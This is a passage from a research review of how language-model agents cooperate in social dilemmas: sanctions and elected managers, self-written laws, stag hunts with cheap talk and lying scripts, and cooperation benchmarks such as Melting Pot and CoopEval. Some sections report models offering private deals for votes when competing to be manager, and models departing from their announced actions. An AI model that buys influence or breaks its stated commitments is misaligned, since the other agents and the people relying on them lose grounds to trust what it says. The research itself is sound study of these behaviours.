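Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation in these percentages. In silent groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% while contributing only 10 of its 20 tokens. In another experiment, Claude workers scored 100% under every manager, but gave about 20 tokens each under a Claude or Grok manager and only 10 under a Qwen manager. Scores also varied a lot between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% in one set of silent groups without a manager and 55.5% in another.

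Mixed groups, in which five different models played together and could talk, are a better test of what the manager added. With an elected manager, all six combinations of models reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five combinations that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. When both Qwen and Grok were present and nobody could punish them, their contributions fell towards zero by the last round. But a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% without a manager.

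A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains more than one likely free-rider. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the manager's fines from that of its rewards, and each condition had only five runs.

Some models used these powers much more than others. Grok often free-rode as an ordinary player, but as a manager it enforced cooperation mainly through punishment, and its groups earned nearly as much as Claude's. GPT-4o almost always contributed, but as a manager it rarely used its powers, and its groups ranked fifth out of six, so an agent that cooperates reliably may still be a poor choice to enforce cooperation. GPT-4o likewise imposed no fines in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

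Putting an elected manager in charge of punishment also gives agents a position to compete for. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. When the manager received 5 extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered them. Groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced their first elected manager, so elections did little to check how managers used their powers.

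### Agents that write their own rules

The experiments so far gave agents fixed rules for sanctions, but research on shared resources has moved towards letting agents make the rules themselves. That research started with GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. The agents could talk but could not pay to sanction each other, and groups of smaller models consistently used up the resource.

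Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a new version in which five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. In the standard setting, the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. Whatever remains after a round's catch doubles, up to that limit:

next stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

If the lake starts full, the agents can catch 50 units a round (10 each) indefinitely. If each tries to catch 11, they empty the lake in the fourth round, and it stays empty because there is nothing left to double. The run ends early if the stock collapses. Each agent needs 7 units a round to survive and draws on its savings if it catches less. An agent that runs out of savings leaves the game for good.

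After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the game, shows the agents a summary of its effects, and puts it to a majority vote. A law that passes runs automatically in every later round. It can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

The experiment included eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They are mostly newer than the models in the experiments above, but none was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in September 2026. Each result below comes from 40 runs. A group counts as surviving if it completes all 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it has expelled members.

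| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch (the five agents need 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Agents could talk in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of being able to make laws. The gain in the abundant lake is promising but uncertain, because it was significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons (p = 0.21).

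A law of this kind avoids second-order free-riding because, if a majority votes for a catch limit, the program enforces it and no agent has to give up any of its own payoff to do so. The law resembles the binding ceiling on contributions that helped people in Ozono and colleagues' experiment in this respect, and it requires a system that can control what every agent does.

The agents mostly preferred catch limits and support for poorer agents over expulsion. About 47% of their proposals limited catches, and 35% of these passed. Another 30% supported poorer agents, and 23% of these passed. Proposals to immediately remove a named agent made up 17% of the total, but only 1.6% of these passed.

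In the smallest lake, removing any agent saves food, whether or not it has overfished, so voting against a removal is not the same as refusing to punish a free-rider. Rehm tested how much it mattered whether an agent deserved removal. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, although the law they were voting on met none of these requirements. Telling voters that the agent would not survive removal reduced approval by only 10 points.

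Agents were also much more likely to vote for a removal if it was delayed. Rehm took one law with a removal clause from an earlier run and had agents vote on different versions of it. About 8% of votes were in favour when the removal was immediate and the summary named the agent, compared with 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. In a follow-up, an immediate removal that named nobody got 15%, so hiding the name explains only a small part of the difference. Most voters understood what the delayed law would do, since two thirds mentioned the removal in their explanations.

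Agents may therefore accept a threat of future punishment far more readily than an immediate punishment. That could help deterrence, but the votes were on a single law, and Rehm did not test whether such threats made agents catch less.

Extended reasoning raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 groups that survived expelled members. A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival by the same amount, but 10 of the 11 groups that survived with it kept all five agents. Reasoning thus helped groups agree on a rule that required sacrifice, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues linked it to free-riding.

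### When sanctions help, and whether rewards can replace them

Cooperation was higher with sanctions in Seyedin and colleagues' mixed groups, where one manager controlled the sanctions, and in Rehm's abundant lake, where agents voted on rules that a program enforced. It was slightly lower with sanctions in Teo's groups, where each agent decided alone whom to fine. These results fit the idea that central control prevents agents from fining the wrong players or leaving others to pay for the fining. But Teo's agents were also smaller models that could not talk, and either difference might explain the result.

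Rewards can in principle replace fines, but sustaining them takes a lot of cooperation. If all seven agents in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets 4.6 back, so it would gain 15.4 by free-riding. Spending six tokens on fines takes 18 from a free-rider, which is enough to deter it, and the group can stop fining once everyone contributes.

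To provide the same incentive with rewards, the others have to give each contributor at least 16 tokens more than a free-rider receives. If all seven contribute, this takes 112 of their 140 sanctioning tokens every round. No welfare is lost, because the tokens only change hands, but each agent could keep 16 tokens by no longer rewarding the others. The temptation to stop rewarding is greatest when everyone cooperates, unlike the temptation to leave fining to others.

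Llama's agents may have come close to meeting this demand. If the ratio of punishments to rewards is calculated from tokens, their earnings imply that each agent gave away well over ten tokens a round as rewards. Those rewards gave agents a reason to contribute only if free-riders would have received less, but these groups had no free-riders, so there is no evidence of whether they would have.

The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' game has a smaller budget for rewards. Its 10 reward tokens give the four workers 30 tokens in total, or 7.5 each, which is less than the 13.6 that each would gain by free-riding. If the manager spends the same amount on fines, it can take 30 tokens from a lone free-rider, more than twice what that worker gains. But if all four free-ride, the fines also come to only 7.5 each. The threat of fines can therefore keep workers contributing once they cooperate, but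 they need some other reason to start, which may be why talk made such a difference.

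## Do groups of language-model agents coordinate on the better outcome?

A group stag hunt isolates the problem of starting cooperation because it has no free-riders to deter. In a public goods game, an agent that contributes nothing may be greedy or may doubt that the others will contribute, and its choice alone doesn't show which. In one four-player stag hunt, each player scores 10 for a joint hunt, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for a failed hunt. An agent that understands these rules and aims only for a high score will hunt hare only because it doubts that the others will hunt stag.

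An agent that tries to finish ahead of the others is an exception, since it gets 3 by hunting hare while they get 0. Some of the prompts below discourage this by instructing agents to maximise only their own score.

### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used these payoffs to test whether messages help. Each group played three rounds, although the prompt mentioned ten. Some groups combined Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, while others consisted of two pairs, each from a single model family. With messages, every agent sent the group one word before choosing. The cooperation rates were:

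| Group | No message | One-word message |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action. The related models probably did better without messages because they tend to make similar choices. The prompt didn't identify their partners, so they had no particular reason to trust one another.

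Some of the improvement may have come from the prompt. For agents with messages, it included an instruction to pick a word that would help them coordinate and a question about which word would convince the others. Agents without messages got no such encouragement. Having agents pick a word but never delivering it would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the messages.

Madmoun and Lahlou compared messages with a curriculum, a series of easier games meant to prepare agents for a harder one. They tested the two methods on different problems, using a ten-round public goods game with fines for the curriculum. Agents first played short prisoner's dilemmas and a public goods game without fines. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts.

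Agents with the full curriculum earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents with no curriculum and 200 if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. When the researchers kept the same games but replaced the lessons with bland advice, agents earned 251.1, so the lessons caused the low earnings. Some lessons recommended defecting from the first round, which may make sense in a three-round dilemma but not in a longer game where fines can deter free-riders.

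### Why a message that binds nobody can work

Game theorists call non-binding messages that don't affect payoffs cheap talk. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both still equilibria, but the messages can make the hunters more confident in each other. With these payoffs, hunters who choose independently need to be at least 67% confident in each other for hunting stag to be worthwhile. A hunter who believes the others' promises to hunt stag has no reason to break her own.

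A hunter who plans to hunt hare also has no reason to lie, since hare yields 3 whatever the others do. But in Clifton's version of the stag hunt, hare yields more if the partner hunts stag, so a player set on hare might lie and say "stag".

Talk can also fail completely. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that game theory allows an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. If everyone ignores what the others say, nobody gains by saying anything informative.

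In a public goods game, a promise is weaker evidence of what a player will do. She benefits from the others' contributions whether or not she contributes, so a contributor and a free-rider have the same reason to promise 20 tokens. Even if the others believe her, she gains by breaking the promise. A promise can be stronger evidence in a repeated game, because the others can stop contributing if she breaks it. Talk greatly increased cooperation in Seyedin and colleagues' repeated public goods games.

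*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games, including a public goods game. Each model received an assigned announcement, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose an action. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the public goods game, any departure that benefits the model harms the group.

This rate doesn't measure how often the models would break their own promises, because they didn't write the announcements and the scenarios covered every possible combination, including some where keeping to the announcement would be pointless. In one game, for example, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so a player who has announced high effort wastes it if another player has announced none.

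Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send one-word messages in the public goods game with fines. With a multiplier of 1.6, average contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. They conclude that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

The two earnings figures may come from games of different lengths, though. With a multiplier of 4, agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each. Full contribution should earn each agent 800 tokens over ten rounds and 480 over six. If the agents with messages also played six rounds at the lower multiplier, they earned about 21 tokens a round, more than the 18 a round that silent agents earned over ten rounds. The results at a multiplier of 4 are also weak evidence about social dilemmas, because each token then returns a full token to its contributor,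 so agents lose nothing by contributing.

Messages may also help some models by making their play less erratic, which has little to do with choosing between equilibria. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play four games for ten rounds. Messages raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four, including Harmony, which has only one equilibrium because cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. Without messages, two of the models switched actions almost every round, even in Harmony.

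### When one agent lies

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same four-player hunt to see what happens when some players are dishonest. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for a component that may mislead the rest of a system.) Groups played five rounds, with 20 groups in each condition. In some groups, a script that always said "stag" took the place of one or two agents. The table gives the percentage of the remaining agents that hunted stag:

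| Scripted players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One, always hunts hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

A scripted player that always hunts hare makes a successful stag hunt impossible, so once it has deceived the other agents, they should hunt hare too. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did so for the rest of the game. Agents that behaved this way averaged 2.42 points a round, close to the 2.4 they would get from one failed stag hunt and four hares. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag, and agents that did this averaged 0.45. After four failed rounds, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust. It chose stag again, which would count as cooperation even though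 the agent had not learned from what the scripted player did.

GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one set of groups that included GPT-4o, it hunted hare before any deception in 8 of 13 games. In one of these games, every player had announced stag, but GPT-4o took differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty.

When the script hunted hare only half the time, the other three agents had a reason to keep hunting stag. If all three had done so, the hunt would have succeeded in about half the rounds and earned them an average of 5 points a round. They averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have earned by always hunting hare. When some agents gave up, the hunt failed for those that continued. But the agents didn't know how often the script would cooperate, so giving up may have been reasonable.

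### Messages that some agents cannot see

El Mir and colleagues also tested honest groups in which some messages were hidden. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's. The researchers explained these limits to some groups but not to others. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag:

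| Visible messages | Agents knew the arrangement | Agents did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Central agent's (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents worried about messages they couldn't see, not because they lacked the information. But the prompts differed in other ways. Prompts that told agents about the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" Prompts that didn't mention the limits left out the number of players and the past actions of unseen players. In a ring, an agent given the second kind of prompt might see two others say "stag" without being told that a fourth player existed.

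The prompt's wording affected success even when agents could see every message. Groups succeeded in 100% of rounds when the prompt left out the number of players, 77% with the ordinary prompt, and 70% when it stated that all messages were visible. The experiment shows that honest agents can coordinate with limited information, but it doesn't show which change to the prompt caused the difference. Not telling agents that some messages are hidden would also leave them unable to allow for a defector they couldn't see.

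### What agents chose and what others saw

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which the simulator reversed some agents' actions. In the main setting, five copies of one model played a stag hunt, which succeeded if at least three of them hunted stag. A successful stag hunter earned 4 points, a hare hunter 2 and an unsuccessful stag hunter 0. Agents chose in turn, and each saw the earlier players' reported actions.

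When an agent designated as corrupted chose stag, the simulator changed its action to hare, and vice versa. It then had the same model write a justification for the new action. The other agents saw only the new action, which also determined whether the hunt succeeded.

Liu and colleagues recorded both the original and the public actions because a failed hunt no longer shows that agents refused to cooperate. If all five choose stag and the simulator reverses three of those choices, only two players hunt stag and the hunt fails. Anyone looking only at the public record would conclude that most agents had given up on cooperation. The two measures of success differed greatly when many agents were corrupted:

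| Corrupted agents | Success by original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall in actual success thus came directly from the reversals, not from agents becoming less willing to hunt stag. The public record probably also influenced agents' choices, since those that had seen only stag reports were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than those that had seen only hare reports.

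Following these reports was often sensible because the actions they listed were the ones that counted, even though the corrupted agents had chosen differently. The scripted liars in El Mir and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, announced one action and took another. To isolate the effect of false information, an experiment would have to change the report but carry out the original action.

The 78% also doesn't estimate how the group would do without corruption, because agents had already seen altered reports when they made many of those choices. There were no uncorrupted groups of five for comparison. The prompt told agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so agents with purely selfish goals might have given up sooner.

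### Watching instead of talking

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) did not let agents exchange messages. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, played 20 rounds of a stag hunt that failed unless all ten joined. Each agent received 20 for a successful hunt, 12 for choosing hare and 0 for a failed hunt. If the agents choose independently, joining has the higher expected payoff only for an agent who is at least about 94% confident that each of the others will join.

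Every agent saw its own history and a summary of the last round, including the result of the hunt and how many agents had chosen hare. The researchers added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. Total welfare, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90, but the overall trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

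Ilami and Heydari say this is because the agents already coordinated almost perfectly without links. The payoffs don't quite support that. On the same scale, constant success would give 2,566 and constant hare hunting 1,540, so groups without links achieved only about half of the possible gain over constant hare hunting. Groups with 25 links did worse, at 1,857. Each setting had only 12 runs, which may be too few to detect an effect when results vary this much.

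Links may also add little because the summary already gives the number of agents that hunted hare, which matters most in this game. Agents still followed the ones they could see. Other things equal, an agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt stag if all the agents it observed had just done so than if none had. Similar copying probably did harm in a public goods game, where agents imitated each other's low contributions and welfare fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all possible links.

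### Recovering after a failed round

To recover from a failed hunt, enough agents have to choose stag again in the same round, and an agent that returns too early gets nothing. El Mir and colleagues' runs with permanent liars can't test whether groups manage this, because the hunt could never succeed. Their runs with a scripted agent that cooperated half the time are more informative. The other agents' rate of choosing stag fell from 97% to about half and stayed there, and the whole group succeeded in only 12% of rounds.

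Even without a scripted player, stag choices fell from 98% to 86% by the third round and did not recover. The agents exchanged messages in every round, so talk that was enough to start cooperation did not reliably restore it. One likely reason is that saying "stag" is less convincing after somebody has said it and then hunted hare. These are averages, however, so some groups may have recovered while others collapsed. A scripted player that lied once and then always cooperated would better test whether talk can restore cooperation.

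Recovery should be easier when a hunt can succeed without everyone, as in Liu and colleagues' main setting. If each agent independently returns to stag with 90% probability, a hunt that needs all ten agents succeeds 35% of the time, while one that needs three out of five succeeds 99%.

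## Does cooperation survive unfamiliar partners and selection for higher payoffs?

Many of the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model or of agents that had learned together. Agents with different owners will often meet unfamiliar partners, and owners will tend to replace agents that earn little with ones that earn more. Either change could undo cooperation that seemed stable in the original group.

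### What familiar partners can hide

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, including accidental ones. Imagine a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma called Password. It defects in the first round, and then cooperates only if its partner also opened with a defection and has cooperated ever since. The table gives a player's total over ten rounds with Skyrms's payoffs:

| Strategy | With a copy of itself | With a constant cooperator | With tit-for-tat | With a constant defector |
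|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| Password | 29 | 40 | 22 | 19 |
| Always defect | 20 | 40 | 22 | 20 |

The first three strategies do almost equally well with copies of themselves, so training scores would hardly distinguish them. But with unfamiliar partners, one is easy to exploit and another defects against partners willing to cooperate. Agents that had all learned Password would also have no reason to drop it, because one that opened with cooperation would permanently lose its partners' cooperation. The LOLA agents in the concert game had a similar problem with unfamiliar partners. Those paired across training runs earned only about half as much as those paired within the same run.

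A payoff is also hard to interpret without knowing who the partners were. Password and constant defection do best among constant cooperators and worst with tit-for-tat. A player can guarantee itself at most 20, by always defecting, and earning more depends on the partner. Researchers therefore test agents with partners that were trained or built separately, a method called cross-play.

### Melting Pot

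Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned this idea into a standard test for reinforcement learners. They give the example of a company whose self-driving cars have to cope with being either a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, because the company doesn't know which they will be.

Melting Pot separates a game's physical world, called the substrate, from the agents in it. Agents can train in the substrate for as long as their designers like. In the test, they can no longer update their policies, and they play in the same substrate with a background population they have never met. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

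These tests have three modes. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. In universalization mode, copies of one trained policy fill every position, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved as that policy does.

The protocol is designed to penalise groups that rely on a fixed division of labour, because it draws each player independently from the trained agents. Two of Hughes and colleagues' five guilt-prone agents did the cleaning in Clean Up. If each agent kept to its role and the test drew five players, about a third of the groups would have fewer than two cleaners and 8% would have none. In universalization mode, any of the three non-cleaning policies would produce a group in which nobody cleans.

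In such a test, punishing defectors raises the agents' scores only if the background players respond to it. Suppose three agents under test play the four-player public goods game with one free-rider from the background population, and each agent earns 24 tokens per round. If the three jointly spend 5 tokens on a fine after the first round and the free-rider contributes from then on, they average 31 tokens each per round over ten rounds. If the free-rider never changes, the fine only lowers their scores.

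*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and used scripts to make some background players respond to others. In Clean Up, for example, one kind of bot cleans only if other players are cleaning, so agents get its help only if they start cleaning themselves.

Another scenario rewards agents for joining an existing convention. Four agents that prefer red berries enter Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, where twelve background players mostly plant green ones. On an all-green map, the four agents earn 1 point per berry. If they plant red anyway and turn a quarter of the map red, only 62.5% as many berries ripen under the game's growth rule as on an all-green map. About a tenth of those berries are red and worth 2 points each to the four agents. If they eat whatever ripens, their reward is about 31%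 lower than on an all-green map, so they do better to accept green.

This scenario may not distinguish an agent that follows the convention from one that free-rides on it. A visitor that never plants also leaves the map green and has more time to eat. Not planting makes it worse off only if the residents zap free-riders.

Agapiou and colleagues tested several ordinary learning methods without tuning them carefully. Most scores were above those of random agents but left a lot of room for improvement. In Clean Up, only agents trained to maximise the group's average reward did significantly better than random ones. Across all the games, though, agents trained that way did worse than self-interested ones. Leibo and colleagues also found that such agents were often less robust with strangers.

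The reported scores can also mislead, because they depend on two reference points. Usually 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of an agent trained on the test itself. In the Coin Game, random agents do so badly that every method appears to do well, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Language models among strangers

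Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues studied the exploitation of language models in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023). In ordinary Diplomacy, players compete to conquer Europe. In this version, they score points for territory they do not use to support armies, so everyone can gain by disarming. Agents built on the best models of the time achieved high welfare, but other players could exploit them. High welfare among agents that all disarm does not show whether they would rearm if a neighbour attacked.

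*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that adapted Melting Pot's protocol for language models. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. Twenty-five teams entered agents, all built on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations and prepare the model's prompts.

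The contest had five settings:

- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to keep to it.
- Contestants on a reality show discuss and play prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken.
- Workers whose boss has cut their wages decide each day whether to strike.

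In the strike, an agent gains by deterring defectors. If enough workers strike, the boss is under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but a worker who breaks the strike earns that day's wage and still benefits from any raise. An agent that merely joins the strike loses its wage and gains nothing if too few others join. It does better if it can persuade others to strike and make strikebreaking hurt their reputations. Reputation matters because the same workers meet again the next day.

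Teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners, again with the agents as residents or visitors. Some of these partners were uncooperative, to test whether the agents could be exploited. The organisers ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and the best agents then played each other.

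Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Averages varied greatly between scenarios, coming close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to persuade others, discourage antisocial behaviour, follow conventions, negotiate or coordinate. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. There were only 14 scenarios, so the score differences between labels may partly reflect other things that made a few scenarios hard.

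Some of the failures had little to do with cooperation. Agents got distracted or lost track of their goals, and sometimes the model produced no meaningful output. Several participants said their agents did much better on the public scenarios, which suggests that their code was fitted too closely to those scenarios. The contest is therefore good evidence that agents can fail with new partners in new situations, but weak evidence about what larger or newer models would do.

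### Four ways of making cooperation pay

CoopEval, the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tested stronger models in simpler games. It counts Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning as two of its six models. The other four were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers matched all six in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and ran each combination three times. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

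The benchmark uses four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In a third, the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise both earn the lower number, plus 2 for the player who chose it and minus 2 for the other. Both would do well if they chose 5, but each gains by going just below the other, and repeating this reasoning leads both to choose 2.

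The fourth is a trust game. The first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each earns 10. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the first earns nothing and the second earns 20. If the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share, each earns 4.

Besides one-shot games, in which agents nearly always defected, the researchers tried four mechanisms:

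- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent actions. In a second version, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done before, and so on.
- *Mediation.* Agents can let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do for any number of players who delegate to it.
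- *Contracts.* Agents can agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does. A contract takes effect only if all of them accept it.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed and voted on the terms themselves. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse for a player than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

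A contract can go further and make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes each player give 2 points to a partner who cooperates, two cooperators still get 2 each because the transfers cancel out, but a lone cooperator now also gets 2 and a lone defector gets only 1.

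In the table, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates fully:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
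| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With repetition, agents cooperated much more in the two games with two players and two actions than in the games with more players or actions, which the average across games does not show.

Changing partners reduced cooperation the most. Tewolde and colleagues extend their proof about grim trigger to the other mechanisms, although for reputation it relies on the longer histories. Agents cooperated less when they had these histories, even though the extra information should help them tell whether a partner had defected out of greed or to punish a defector. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

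The models sometimes went against the incentives in other ways too. When they saw only the partner's actions, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a higher chance should make a good reputation more valuable. One possible reason for the low scores is that a few defectors can spoil many relationships when partners keep changing, because everyone else then has to judge who was at fault in each dispute.

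Contracts probably did best because an agent under a good contract doesn't need to predict its partner or think about later rounds. But they require somebody to enforce the payments, and they can redistribute a lot of money. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude 0.85, less than the 1 point Claude would have earned if nobody had contributed. These figures varied widely between runs, but they show that some participants can lose even when the average payoff is high.

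### What happens when owners switch to better earners

To see what competition would do to these populations, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies with above-average payoffs grow in share. At each step, if model *i* has share *x*ᵢ of the population and earns *f*ᵢ on average against the current population, its new share is

*x*ᵢ e^(0.1 *f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ e^(0.1 *f*ⱼ).

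The denominator sums the same quantity over all models to keep the shares adding to 1. The models start with equal shares, and the calculation runs for 1,000 steps.

Suppose half of a population plays Trigger and half always defects, with Skyrms's payoffs and δ at 0.8. Trigger players average 3 points a round with each other and 1.8 with defectors, or 2.4 overall. Defectors average 2.4 with Trigger players and 2 with each other, or 2.2 overall. After one step, the share of Trigger players rises to 50.5%, and keeps rising until almost nobody defects. But if Trigger players start below a quarter of the population, defectors earn more and take over. In a one-round game, defectors take over from any mixed starting point.

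Selection had the same two effects in CoopEval:

| Mechanism | Average score with equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This calculation used payoffs that the researchers had already measured and changed only how often each model met the others, so no model learned anything during it. In repeated games, models that cooperated well with each other earned more than models that often defected or failed to build cooperation. As the lower-earning models became rarer, the others met more partners they could cooperate with. In the traveller's dilemma, this raised the average payoff from 3.08 to 5, the highest possible.

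The score of 0.99 is therefore not evidence that agents cooperate with strangers. The 0.59 is a better measure because it comes from the full mix of models. Each combination had only three runs, so selection may also have favoured some pairings that did well by chance. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply selection to the reputation mechanisms, where an agent's payoff depends on a whole population's history, not a single match-up. The effect of selection on agents whose partners keep changing is therefore unknown.

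A model's rank can change a lot as the population changes. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest after selection. Simple averages also depend on which models the researchers included. In the table of strategies above, adding more constant cooperators would raise Password's average even if it played the same way.

The benchmark therefore also reports deviation ratings, which don't change when researchers add copies of a model. A hypothetical coordinator recommends a model to each user, choosing recommendations that give users as little reason as possible to ignore them. Each model is then ranked by how well a user would do by always choosing it instead of following the recommendation. GPT-4o came last under every mechanism for which the researchers could calculate the ratings. In some cases it identified the best action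 but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Selection in a stag hunt

Tewolde and colleagues ran the same models in a stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Without any mechanism, agents averaged 3.67 points. Selection raised the average to 5, presumably the payoff for a successful hunt, although it had made cooperation rarer in the social dilemmas. A model that hunts stag can outperform more cautious ones if enough of its partners also hunt stag, so selection can favour the better equilibrium.

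Reputation also had a very different effect in the stag hunt. Agents averaged 4.96 when they saw their new partners' past actions, more than under any other mechanism. A partner's record only has to show that the partner will probably hunt stag, whereas in a dilemma it also has to give agents a reason not to exploit that partner.

Contracts helped least, with an average of 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 3.53 with contracts, about the same as with no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, and a stag hunt needs no payments.

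### Hundreds of agents

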